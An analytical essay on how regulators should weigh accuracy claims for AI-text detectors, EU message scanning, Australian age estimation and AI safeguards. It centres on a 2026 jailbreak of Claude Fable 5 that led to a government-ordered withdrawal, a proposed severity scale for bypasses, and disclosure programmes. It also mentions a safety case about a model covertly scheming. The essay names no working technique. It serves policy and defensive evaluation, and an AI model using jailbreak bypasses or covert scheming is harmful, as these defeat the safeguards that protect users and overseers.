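Vanderbilt switched Turnitin's detector off in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and calculated that a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 false flags. Davis did the same calculation for 148,547 assessments at Washington State and got about 1,485. Both calculations use the vendor's error rate, not one the universities measured, and both assume that people wrote every paper. They were reasonable grounds for caution, but not evidence that Turnitin had exaggerated its detector's accuracy.

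The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) reports that staff found more than one human-written text that Turnitin scored as 100% AI, but it doesn't say how many texts they tested. It also states that "there are no products on the market that can effectively identify GenAI". Waterloo cited research from 2023 and 2024 on detector reliability, and Jabarian and Imas had published their results only days before Waterloo's decision took effect. Waterloo had good reasons to drop an expensive product it couldn't verify, but its claim about every product on the market went well beyond its evidence.

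A court has also overturned a penalty. Adelphi University in New York State ordered a student to attend a plagiarism workshop after Turnitin scored his essay as 100% AI. His parents tried two other detectors, which classified it as human. In January, Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the university's finding. The professor had later sent an email that undermined the accusation, the university had ignored the other detectors' results, and the official who decided the case had also handled the appeal. The ruling does not depend on how often any of the three detectors is wrong, so it only weakly supports the view that courts have found Turnitin unreliable.

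More universities are now leaving Turnitin, again for varying reasons. Southampton left because it objected to students' work being used to train AI, which Turnitin denies doing, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026). *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have since decided not to renew. Other universities have kept the detector but restricted its use. Melbourne requires additional evidence before staff report a student, although Farrago, a student publication there, found that people often fail to distinguish a flag from evidence.

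Buyers still have trouble checking vendors' accuracy claims. Jabarian told the Chicago Booth Review (*Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*) that vendors' websites claim 99% success and that a customer can check this only by running a benchmark like his. Most schools can't do that, but a group of universities or an education ministry could.

### Scanning private messages in the European Union

In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption from its privacy rules that let email and messaging companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. In May 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a permanent law that would let authorities order companies to scan for known abuse images, new abuse images, or grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes.

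The Commission's impact assessment, which set out the case for the proposal, cited a different figure for each. For known images, software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA compares a digital fingerprint of each picture with a list, and the Commission put its false-positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion. For new images, the assessment cited a classifier from Thorn, an American non-profit that supplies detection software. At one setting, 99.9% of the images the classifier flagged were abuse images, and it found 80% of the abuse images in the test data. For grooming, the assessment cited a Microsoft tool with a reported accuracy of 88%.

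All three figures came from people who had helped make the tools. The first goes back to Hany Farid, a computer scientist who worked on PhotoDNA, and the others to Thorn and Microsoft. They could still be accurate, but they were weak evidence for a law covering hundreds of millions of people.

The figures also measure different things. Thorn's 99.9% is a precision, so it depends on how common abuse images were in the test data. If half the test images showed abuse, the classifier's false-positive rate was about 0.08%. With the same error rates, most of its flags would be wrong in any collection where fewer than one image in 1,000 showed abuse, and the share in private messages is probably far lower. The Commission took Microsoft's 88% to mean that 12 of every 100 flagged conversations would be innocent. That would follow if Microsoft had measured precision, but not if it had measured accuracy.

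The temporary law required companies to report their errors every year, but in its first report on the law, in December 2023, the Commission found that companies had counted different things in different ways. It said the data were insufficient to determine definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, though it saw no sign that the scanning was disproportionate. So a year and a half after proposing compulsory scanning, the Commission still couldn't say how often voluntary scanning made errors. When the EU extended the temporary law in 2024, it introduced a standard form for the companies' reports.

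Other evidence supports the figures for known images better than those for new images and grooming. A 2023 study for the European Parliament judged detection of known images to be fairly accurate, and detection of new images and grooming to be much less so. But people can evade even the matching of known images by altering them. Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye showed in 2022 that small changes could get more than 99.9% of images past several fingerprinting methods, although PhotoDNA was not among them.

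Opponents of the proposal often cite police statistics. German federal police received 205,728 reports in 2024 through the American clearing house that collects them from technology companies, and judged about 48% not criminally relevant. Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020, confirmed abuse material in 852 and classed 471 as false positives. These figures matter to anyone whose private photographs end up with the police, but they don't measure any detector's error rate. Companies report under American law, so German police may set aside a picture that the software matched correctly but that isn't illegal in Germany. The reports also combine all kinds of detection, including user complaints.

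In November 2023 the European Parliament voted to limit the proposal's scanning orders to suspects and to exclude encrypted messages. Two years later, the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their version and proposed to make voluntary scanning permanent. At the end of 2025 the two sides still had to agree on a text. The temporary law was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the Commission had proposed extending it by two years.

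The Commission repeated the toolmakers' figures for detecting new images and grooming with more confidence than anyone outside the companies could justify. It did not clearly overstate the accuracy of matching known images.

### Age estimation in Australia

Australia's parliament passed a law in November 2024 that requires social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. It took effect on 10 December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Platforms can largely choose how to check age. They can ask for identity documents, infer a user's age from behaviour, or use software that estimates age from a picture of the face.

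The government had already commissioned a trial of these technologies, but parliament voted before there were any results, so legislators can't have relied on the trial's figures. Ministers later cited the trial as proof that the law was workable.

The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that tests and certifies age-checking products, led the trial and examined more than 60 technologies. Its final report, published around the start of September 2025, concluded that age checks could be private, robust and effective, and that no single method suited every case. The company's business depends on the industry it was testing, which is a reason for some caution. But it was not selling any of the products, so its findings were better evidence than the vendors' own figures.

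Face estimation can keep out most young children, but it is least reliable near 16, the age that matters most for this law. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that, in the early results, estimates were within 18 months of the true age in 85% of cases. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely to be too high or too low, the software would estimate a child of 15 and a half to be at least 16 about a third of the time, and would wrongly reject someone of 16 and a half equally often. It would let through only about 3% of children who had just turned 14.

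Critics such as Lisa Given, an information scientist at RMIT University in Melbourne, have pointed to errors of this kind. The trial's defenders reply that its report discloses a zone of uncertainty around the age limit and recommends a second check, such as an identity document, for people in that zone. The reply is fair, but many 16-year-olds have no such document, and a second check means handing over more personal data. NIST's separate 2024 evaluation of six age-estimation programs found larger errors for female faces, so some groups will need the second check more often.

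The trial does not seem to have hidden its error figures, but its headline, "Age checks can be done", was weaker. The headline is true if it means that products exist and usually work, but it didn't specify a level of performance, so no result could have shown it to be false.

In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The total shows that the companies acted on a large scale, but it is weak evidence of how accurately they estimated ages, because one child can have several accounts and platforms could find many of the accounts from birth dates users had already given. To judge the age checks, eSafety would need to know how many children under 16 still have accounts and how many older users lost theirs by mistake.

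### What went wrong in each case

People changed the meaning of figures as they passed them on. The FTC called a sensitivity an accuracy, Turnitin called the share of flags that were wrong a false-positive rate, and the European Commission read an accuracy as a precision. These mistakes made some products look better and others worse, so salesmanship can't explain all of them. A regulator can prevent most of them by asking for the raw counts.

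The authorities also mostly counted what the technology caught. Australian Catholic University counted referrals, EU companies counted reports, and eSafety counted removed accounts. Nobody could calculate from these figures how many innocent people the systems flagged or how many guilty ones they missed. EU law did require error reporting, but the results were of little use because they had no common format.

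The harm in universities came largely from how they used detection scores. Turnitin had told its customers not to rely on the score alone, but some staff did. Universities could have prevented many of these cases by enforcing that rule, even without a better detector.

In the EU, outsiders can hardly test software that detects child abuse images. Anyone can collect old essays and run them through an AI-text detector, but possessing child abuse images is a crime, so researchers can't simply assemble a test set. An independent test would need a body with legal permission to hold the material.

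Australia obtained the most independent evidence of the three before its rule took effect, but parliament had already chosen the policy and the age. The trial came too late to help parliament decide whether the technology could enforce a limit of 16, though it could still influence how platforms checked ages.

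## What a reported bypass proves: the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5

One bypass refutes the claim that nobody can get past a safeguard, because that claim covers every possible request. It does not refute the claim that the safeguard stops 99% of malware requests or makes attacks too expensive for most criminals.

The harm a bypass makes possible depends mainly on capability gain, which is what the bypass lets an attacker do that tools already available do not. A bypass that only gets a chatbot to repeat a textbook gives the attacker no new capability. No safeguard is perfect, so a regulator who acted whenever a bypass existed could act against every model on the market.

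In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 after learning of a bypass. Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, has not published their report, and the government has not published its reasoning, so outsiders have to judge the order from what interested parties have said about it.

### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The company had said that models of this class were too good at hacking to release to the general public, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on its safeguards. Within two days, Amazon's researchers had found that a reworded request got past those safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

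*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces how the finding reached the government. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, including those from other companies.

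On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. Just after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that used export controls to bar foreigners from accessing Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, without government approval. US rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models for everyone.

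Talks in Washington ended without agreement on 16 June. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms in private. Officials may have decided that the bypass was minor or that the new filter had removed a real danger.

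### The officials' case

Officials cited national security, but Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no details of the threat. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports the fullest public defence of the order, which came from David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had been the White House's AI chief until March. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was bound to be serious, and he pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

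That argument is reasonable, because if Mythos 5 really was too dangerous for the public, officials had to take any hole in Fable 5's safeguards seriously until they knew how large it was. But Sacks said his account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is second-hand. The two sides also disagree about how much time Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the deadline was 90 minutes, while a White House official told Politico that the order followed hours of "begging".

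The bypass may not have been the government's only reason for the order. Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the bypass.

### Anthropic's case

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. Anthropic also said it had reviewed a written report that it believed was behind the order. The company therefore had evidence about the bypass, but lacked an explanation from the government.

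Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass did not matter much. Before launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal bypass. Anthropic said that requiring every company to withdraw models over a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

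On 30 June Anthropic said that three less capable models (its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) had found the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a fact it had not mentioned on 12 June. It added that all the models it tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

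Anthropic described what the bypass unlocked as routine defensive work that its filters block only as a precaution. But it put exploit development in its high-risk group when it listed what those filters are for. Defenders and attackers can need the same code, so the company may have been right to call this example harmless, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the code.

### Was the comparison hard enough?

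Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report gave attackers little or nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have produced. The flaws in the report were either already public or planted by the researchers. If weaker models could find them all, finding them was too easy a task to distinguish a very good hacking model from a mediocre one.

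A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. They should also be new, because a model may have read about published ones during training. If someone used the bypass and Fable 5 found 2 of 100 such flaws, the capability gain would be small. If it found 90, its safeguards would be blocking very little and Sacks would have been right to worry. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has given results only for the flaws in the report. The government has not published any test.

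### Second opinions

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to read the report. She created Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report software flaws, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report. She concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work, and that Anthropic could not stop it from doing that work without making the model worse for defenders. Kahn (2026), writing in *Fortune*, notes that the bypass as she describes it did not unlock Mythos's ability to combine several flaws into a whole attack on its own, but that attackers could still use the technique to find flaws.

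Willison (2026) quotes Moussouris telling *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration considered her a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she read the report correctly. The fact that Anthropic chose her is a better reason for caution.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter from security professionals asking the government to lift the order. It argued that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". SC Media counted 126 signatures, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. The letter therefore shows what many practitioners thought of current models, but it does not amount to 126 checks of the bypass. Some security professionals criticised the letter. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company,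 said its statements contradicted each other. Davi Ottenheimer also opposed the order, but accused some signatories of playing down abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat.

According to Anthropic, the government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation praised how hard the safeguards are to get past. That praise does not show what the June bypass gave an attacker.

Some of the confusion arose because there was no settled procedure. On 2 June the president had ordered agencies to set up a classified process for testing advanced models. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that Lutnick acted before that process could have started, and that nobody had established who decides when government testers and a developer disagree.

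### What outsiders cannot check

| Claim | Who makes it | What the public lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass unlocked dangerous abilities | Officials and Sacks | Any test results or written reasoning |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | The flaws, the number of tries and the models' answers |
| The model did ordinary defensive work | Moussouris | Amazon's report |
| The safeguards are extraordinarily strong | Government testers, according to Anthropic | The testers' own statement and figures |
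| Anthropic refused to fix the bypass | Sacks | A record of the talks |

Amazon had good reason to withhold the full report while the bypass still worked, but it could have published the number of flaws, the number of attempts and the results for each model without revealing the technique. Official secrecy has also continued. In August the White House announced its framework for evaluating advanced models but did not release it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*).

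The new filter helps settle the dispute over whether Anthropic could fix the fault. It was ready within 18 days and almost always stops the reported technique, so a narrow fix was possible. Its extra false alarms bore out Moussouris's warning about harm to defenders. She complains in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders now get a weaker model for some of their daily work, and that most will never qualify for Mythos 5. Anthropic has not said how many legitimate requests the change affects, so nobody outside the company can weigh this harm against the benefit.

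In July, the non-profit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get Fable 5 and three rival models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. Fable 5 had its new filter by then, so the result may not apply to the June version. A model that withstood the testing may also still have a bypass. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave, reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026) that someone had found a universal bypass for Sol that produced help with cyberattacks.

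### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for grading bypasses, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate flaws, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out. A grader scores each bypass on four axes:

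| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
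| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using AI models. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If the output lists many flaws and most are false alarms, an attacker still needs an expert to pick out the real ones, so the capability gain score is lower.

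The grader adds up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the grader can raise the level but not lower it. The grader might raise it for a bypass that revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, even if the technique was unreliable.

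Adding the scores makes sense if they work like logarithms. The harm from a bypass depends roughly on how many attackers obtain it, what share of them can make it work, how many targets it covers and how much the attackers gain each time. These quantities multiply, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. If attackers gain nothing, the product is zero, which has no logarithm, so that case needs its own rule. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit" but does not give this explanation, and it has not shown that a step on one axis matters as much as a step on another.

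Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain and the severity would both have been large. The capability gain from the same bypass today would be zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

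### Who decides what counts as an existing tool

If Anthropic's account is right, the June bypass added no capability and would be rated CJS-0. So, within weeks of losing its product, the company proposed a scale on which the bypass that caused the loss would hardly count. This is a reason to examine the scale closely, but it doesn't make the scale wrong. In February, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) had already noted that today's advanced capability may become commonplace defensive practice. Anthropic belongs to the forum, an industry body, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who object to companies grading bypasses of their own models, also support the scale.

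The rule against lowering a level only partly limits the company's discretion. A company that wants a low result can score capability gain low at the start, and a score of zero ends the process. An outside grader would be a better protection. The draft also includes no figures on how often two graders would reach the same level.

The baseline causes a deeper problem because it rises with each release. Suppose five companies release poorly protected models, each slightly better at hacking than the last. A bypass of each model scores low because the previous model already counts as an existing tool, so no score reflects the combined gain to attackers. A company with weak safeguards can also make a bypass of a competitor's model look less serious. It is unclear whether a model that attackers can use only through a bypass should count as an existing tool. In June, Anthropic made the stricter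 comparison, saying that other models could find the flaws without a bypass. The scale should require that comparison.

Comparing a bypass with existing tools is still the right way to judge what withdrawing one model would achieve, since people can keep using the others. To track how dangerous AI is becoming, a regulator also needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026. Each score should carry a date, because it may fall as other tools improve or rise if someone publishes the technique.

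An independent body could maintain the baseline. Britain's AISI already tests leading open-weight models on cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, from tasks for novices with some technical skill to expert work. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so the abilities of these models are a sensible minimum for what "existing tools" can do.

0DIN, a programme that rewards people who report bypasses, gives more widespread bypasses higher scores. Scores run from 0 to 10, and under the formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 40% of the score depends on the share of companies and models affected. The rest depends on how many subjects the technique works for and how dangerous the output is. A bypass that works on every model tested therefore gets at least 4, even if it reveals only what a search engine would. The same bypass would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. 0DIN's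 score is useful for deciding which weakness the industry should fix first, but it would be a poor basis for withdrawing one company's model.

Even an accurately measured capability gain does not show how many attacks will follow. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) gives examples of capabilities that researchers studied at length but never became practical threats. Anthropic's scale partly accounts for this by including how easy a bypass is to find and use, but it does not cover whether anyone would prefer the bypass to the methods that criminals already have.

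*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners, with the Frontier Model Forum proposing its own rating system in November. The system is still a proposal, and it comes from the industry whose products it would grade. Much like the July draft, it covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

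### Proposals for reporting bypasses

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people who find bypasses often have nowhere safe to report them. Of the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite route. For bypasses related to chemical and biological weapons, both require researchers to sign agreements that stop them from discussing their findings without permission, even after a fix. The companies also grade the findings themselves, usually by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to understate them. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, about a universal bypass in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

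After the June order, Anthropic launched a more open programme for reporting cyber bypasses of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to accept reports year-round, publish its grading criteria and share bypasses with other companies. Secrecy agreements should cover dangerous details but let researchers inform governments and, after a fix or a set period, describe their work in general terms. Researchers who disagree with a grade should be able to appeal to an independent expert, and developers should publish how often they overrule these experts.

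For the longer term, the two propose a clearinghouse that would grade each bypass, alert all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center has handled software flaws similarly since 1988. In June the treasury secretary heard about the bypass by telephone from the head of another company, and a clearinghouse might have sent him an independent grade as well.

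Both authors work in this field and could gain from better-funded reporting, but the problems they describe are real. Google objects that fixing bypasses takes long-term work and that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples. A clearinghouse would also hold a large collection of working bypasses, which criminals would want to steal.

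The June order may discourage reporting. Amazon told the government about a fault, and the next day a company in which Amazon had invested billions had to withdraw its best models. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing what they find if doing so can trigger enforcement. It proposes that the Commerce Department restrict a model only after a written finding from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A report like Amazon's would then lead to a government test before any restriction.

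## Combining unequal evidence into one judgement

Regulators seldom receive one decisive study of a safeguard. They get several documents that measure different things, and have to turn them into one decision. An invented file shows what makes this hard. The maker of a malware filter, now at version 2.3, claims that security professionals who know about the filter, with 50 tries at each goal, can reach no more than 1% of malware-writing goals. It also claims that the filter blocks no more than 2% of ordinary programming requests. The regulator has five documents:

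- On its product page, the vendor advertises that the filter "blocks 99% of harmful requests". Its staff sent 10,000 plainly worded requests, and the filter blocked 9,900.
- The authors of a peer-reviewed paper tried a fixed list of 1,000 published attack prompts, and the filter stopped 980. It also wrongly blocked 10 of 1,000 ordinary programming questions.
- In a preprint, an independent team reports that three specialists who knew how the filter worked had 50 tries at each of 40 malware goals. They reached none.
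- The vendor ran a bug bounty for three months, and nobody reported a universal bypass. The vendor doesn't disclose how many people tried.
- A government laboratory spent two weeks attacking version 2.1 and found a universal bypass on the third day. The vendor says it has since fixed the problem, but the laboratory hasn't tested the filter again.

### Why counting studies misleads

Four of the five documents are favourable to the filter, so a regulator who counted them would accept the vendor's claims. Counting gives the vendor's plain requests the same weight as the specialists' attacks, although only the attacks are evidence of what professionals can do. It also lets four favourable results outweigh a universal bypass, which would refute the first claim by itself if it still worked.

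Counting how many studies favour each conclusion can mislead even when every study is sound and asks the same question. Suppose attackers can reach 3% of malware goals, and ten teams each test 20 goals. Each team has a 54% chance of seeing no failures, so on average five or six of the ten will report a clean result. Adding more teams that each test 20 goals makes a majority of clean results more likely. If a regulator instead pooled the ten teams' raw counts, attackers would reach about six of the 200 goals on average, and the chance of seeing no failures would be only 0.2%.

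### A graded profile

The regulator can instead grade each document on the features that affect how much it proves. Independence in this table means independence from both the vendor and the data behind the other documents.

| | Risk of bias | Directness | Adaptive | Precision | Independence | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's 99% | High | Poor | No | High | None | Current |
| Peer-reviewed test | Low | Fair | No | High | Partial | Current |
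| Preprint | Some | Good | Yes | Low | Full | Current |
| Bug bounty | High | Fair | Yes, effort unknown | Unknown | None | Current |
| Government test | Low | Good, except for the version | Yes | Enough to refute, not to estimate a rate | Full | Two versions old |

The peer-reviewed test gets only "partial" for independence because the vendor may have trained the filter on the same public prompts. The preprint has some risk of bias because the team chose its own 40 goals and published no plan beforehand.

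The regulator shouldn't add up the grades in each row. As under GRADE, it should rate the certainty separately for each question:

| Question | Main evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Does the filter stop plain requests? | Vendor's test and peer-reviewed paper | Moderate |
| Does it block no more than 2% of programming requests? | Peer-reviewed paper: 1.0%, with an upper limit of 1.8% | Moderate |
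| Do professionals reach no more than 1% of goals? | Preprint: 0 of 40, which is compatible with up to 7% | Low |
| Is version 2.3 free of universal bypasses? | Bug bounty and government test of version 2.1 | Very low |

The file therefore supports using the filter to stop casual misuse, and it suggests that programmers will rarely notice the filter. It does not settle the claim about professionals. The regulator's easiest next step is to ask the laboratory to try its old bypass on version 2.3. If the bypass works, the claim is false, whatever the other documents contain. If it fails, the regulator learns less, because a small variation might still work.

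A regulator still has to make a decision from a profile like this. One worried about professional criminals has to act on the two weakest rows, and may be tempted to average them with the stronger ones. Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes the problems with using a single rating in a tool that finds policy research. At first, a language model gave each document up to five stars, but the ratings were inconsistent and users couldn't tell where they came from. The developers now show each document's type and score it by fixed rules. For a group of similar policies, the tool takes the highest qualifying score and caps it if there is only one study or the sample is small.

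A cap like that would sensibly limit the weight given to the preprint's 40 goals. But the tool classifies documents by type from their titles and abstracts, so it could easily miss that the peer-reviewed study used only old attacks.

### A safety case

A safety case sets out, step by step, why people should accept a system as safe for a particular use. The author breaks a main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence, and records known objections, which specialists call defeaters. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. A safety case for the vendor's first claim might look like this:

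The claim that professionals reach no more than 1% of malware goals in the public product rests on four assumptions, and the file has evidence for only the first two. The first is that the tested goals resemble what criminals want, which is the preprint team's judgement. The second is that the testers were at least as capable as the professionals in the claim, for which the evidence is the testers' records. The third is that the public product runs the version they tested. The fourth is that the test was large enough to show a rate of 1% or less, and a result of 0 of 40 is not enough to do so. The objection that the bypass of version 2.1 may still work also remains open.

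Laying out the argument step by step shows that the vendor's 99% figure supports none of the steps. It also shows that nobody has confirmed which version the public uses, a gap that did not appear in the graded profile.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) extends such an argument to an estimate of harm. Its hypothetical developer adds the time skilled testers need to evade the safeguards to the time a novice would need with an unprotected model. Suppose a novice would have a 20% chance of success after 10 weeks with the unprotected model, and evading the safeguards for the same requests would take another 15 weeks. The novice would then reach the 20% chance only after 25 weeks, by which time many novices would have given up. The developer averages the chance of success over how long novices are willing to persist, then multiplies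 by the number of attempts a year and the harm from each success. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the AI gives the risk the AI adds.

The developer continues testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. When Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal bypass, the risk took three months to cross their limit, so a correction within a month would have been fast enough. They call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Several branches of their argument also end in "expert assessment". The diagram of the argument shows where that judgement enters but does not make it more reliable.

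A developer that wants to release a product may not look hard for objections to its own safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed a real safety case from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the company, causing such harm would require both basic awareness of its own situation and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and tests suggested the model lacked at least one.

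Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument. They found that the company had not defined "severe harm", and they doubted that causing it required such stealth. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, without anyone hiding anything. The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. The evidence for the invented filter has the same gap, because stopping a list of prompts does not show that the filter would stop attackers.

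Feakins and colleagues raise the more basic objection that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the practice. In aviation, the case covers decisions from the first design to the end of service. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its dangers throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the proof. A case put together just before release can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely endorses a decision already made.

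Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers can't simply copy aviation, because they discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. The argument for safety therefore has to rely more on testing than it does for an aircraft. But developers also make design choices that a case could cover, such as which dangerous material to leave out of the training data.

### Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating is the only one of the three methods that produces a single probability. The regulator starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence:

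> likelihood ratio = chance of this evidence if the claim is true / chance of this evidence if the claim is false

A ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference. Vendors tend to publish flattering figures whether or not their filters can withstand professionals. If this vendor would publish its 99% figure 90% of the time when its claim is true and 75% of the time when it is false, the ratio for that figure is 90/75, or 1.2. Suppose the ratio for the preprint is 5. Even odds then become 1 × 1.2 × 5, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 86%.

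Suppose a consultancy then publishes a report on the filter that uses only data from the preprint team's attempts. A regulator who multiplies the odds by 5 again for this report gets 30 to 1, or about 97%. The remaining doubt has shrunk from 14% to 3%, although nobody has attacked the filter again. The second report should have a ratio close to 1, because anyone who had read the preprint would expect the report's results whether or not the claim was true. It could deserve a slightly higher ratio if the consultancy had checked the data for mistakes.

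Overlap between tests is often hard to see. Two teams may use the same public prompts, or the same AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) treats confidence in a claim as the share of possible doubts that the evidence removes. By this measure, two lines of evidence that each give 49% confidence together give 74% if they are independent, 49% if they remove the same doubts, and 98% if they remove entirely different ones. A regulator who doesn't know how two tests are related should calculate the combined confidence under each assumption.

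Adding a different kind of evidence usually helps more than repeating the same kind. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) gives a worked example in which a second, different line of evidence cut the remaining doubt to a third. But the paper also shows that an entirely favourable second line can sometimes lower confidence. For example, a regulator who sees a second spotless result might suspect that the AI model judging both tests can't recognise working malware, which would make the first result worthless too.

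*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes that no measure of confidence should ever fall when additional evidence is consistent with earlier observations. Littlewood and Wright's result complicates this rule by showing that a correct probability calculation can violate it.

### Where the ratios come from

The regulator can calculate the preprint's ratio from its counts, but only after deciding what "false" means. If professionals can reach 1% of goals, the chance that they reach none of 40 is 67%. The ratio depends on the alternative:

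| If the claim is false, professionals reach | Chance of 0 in 40 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
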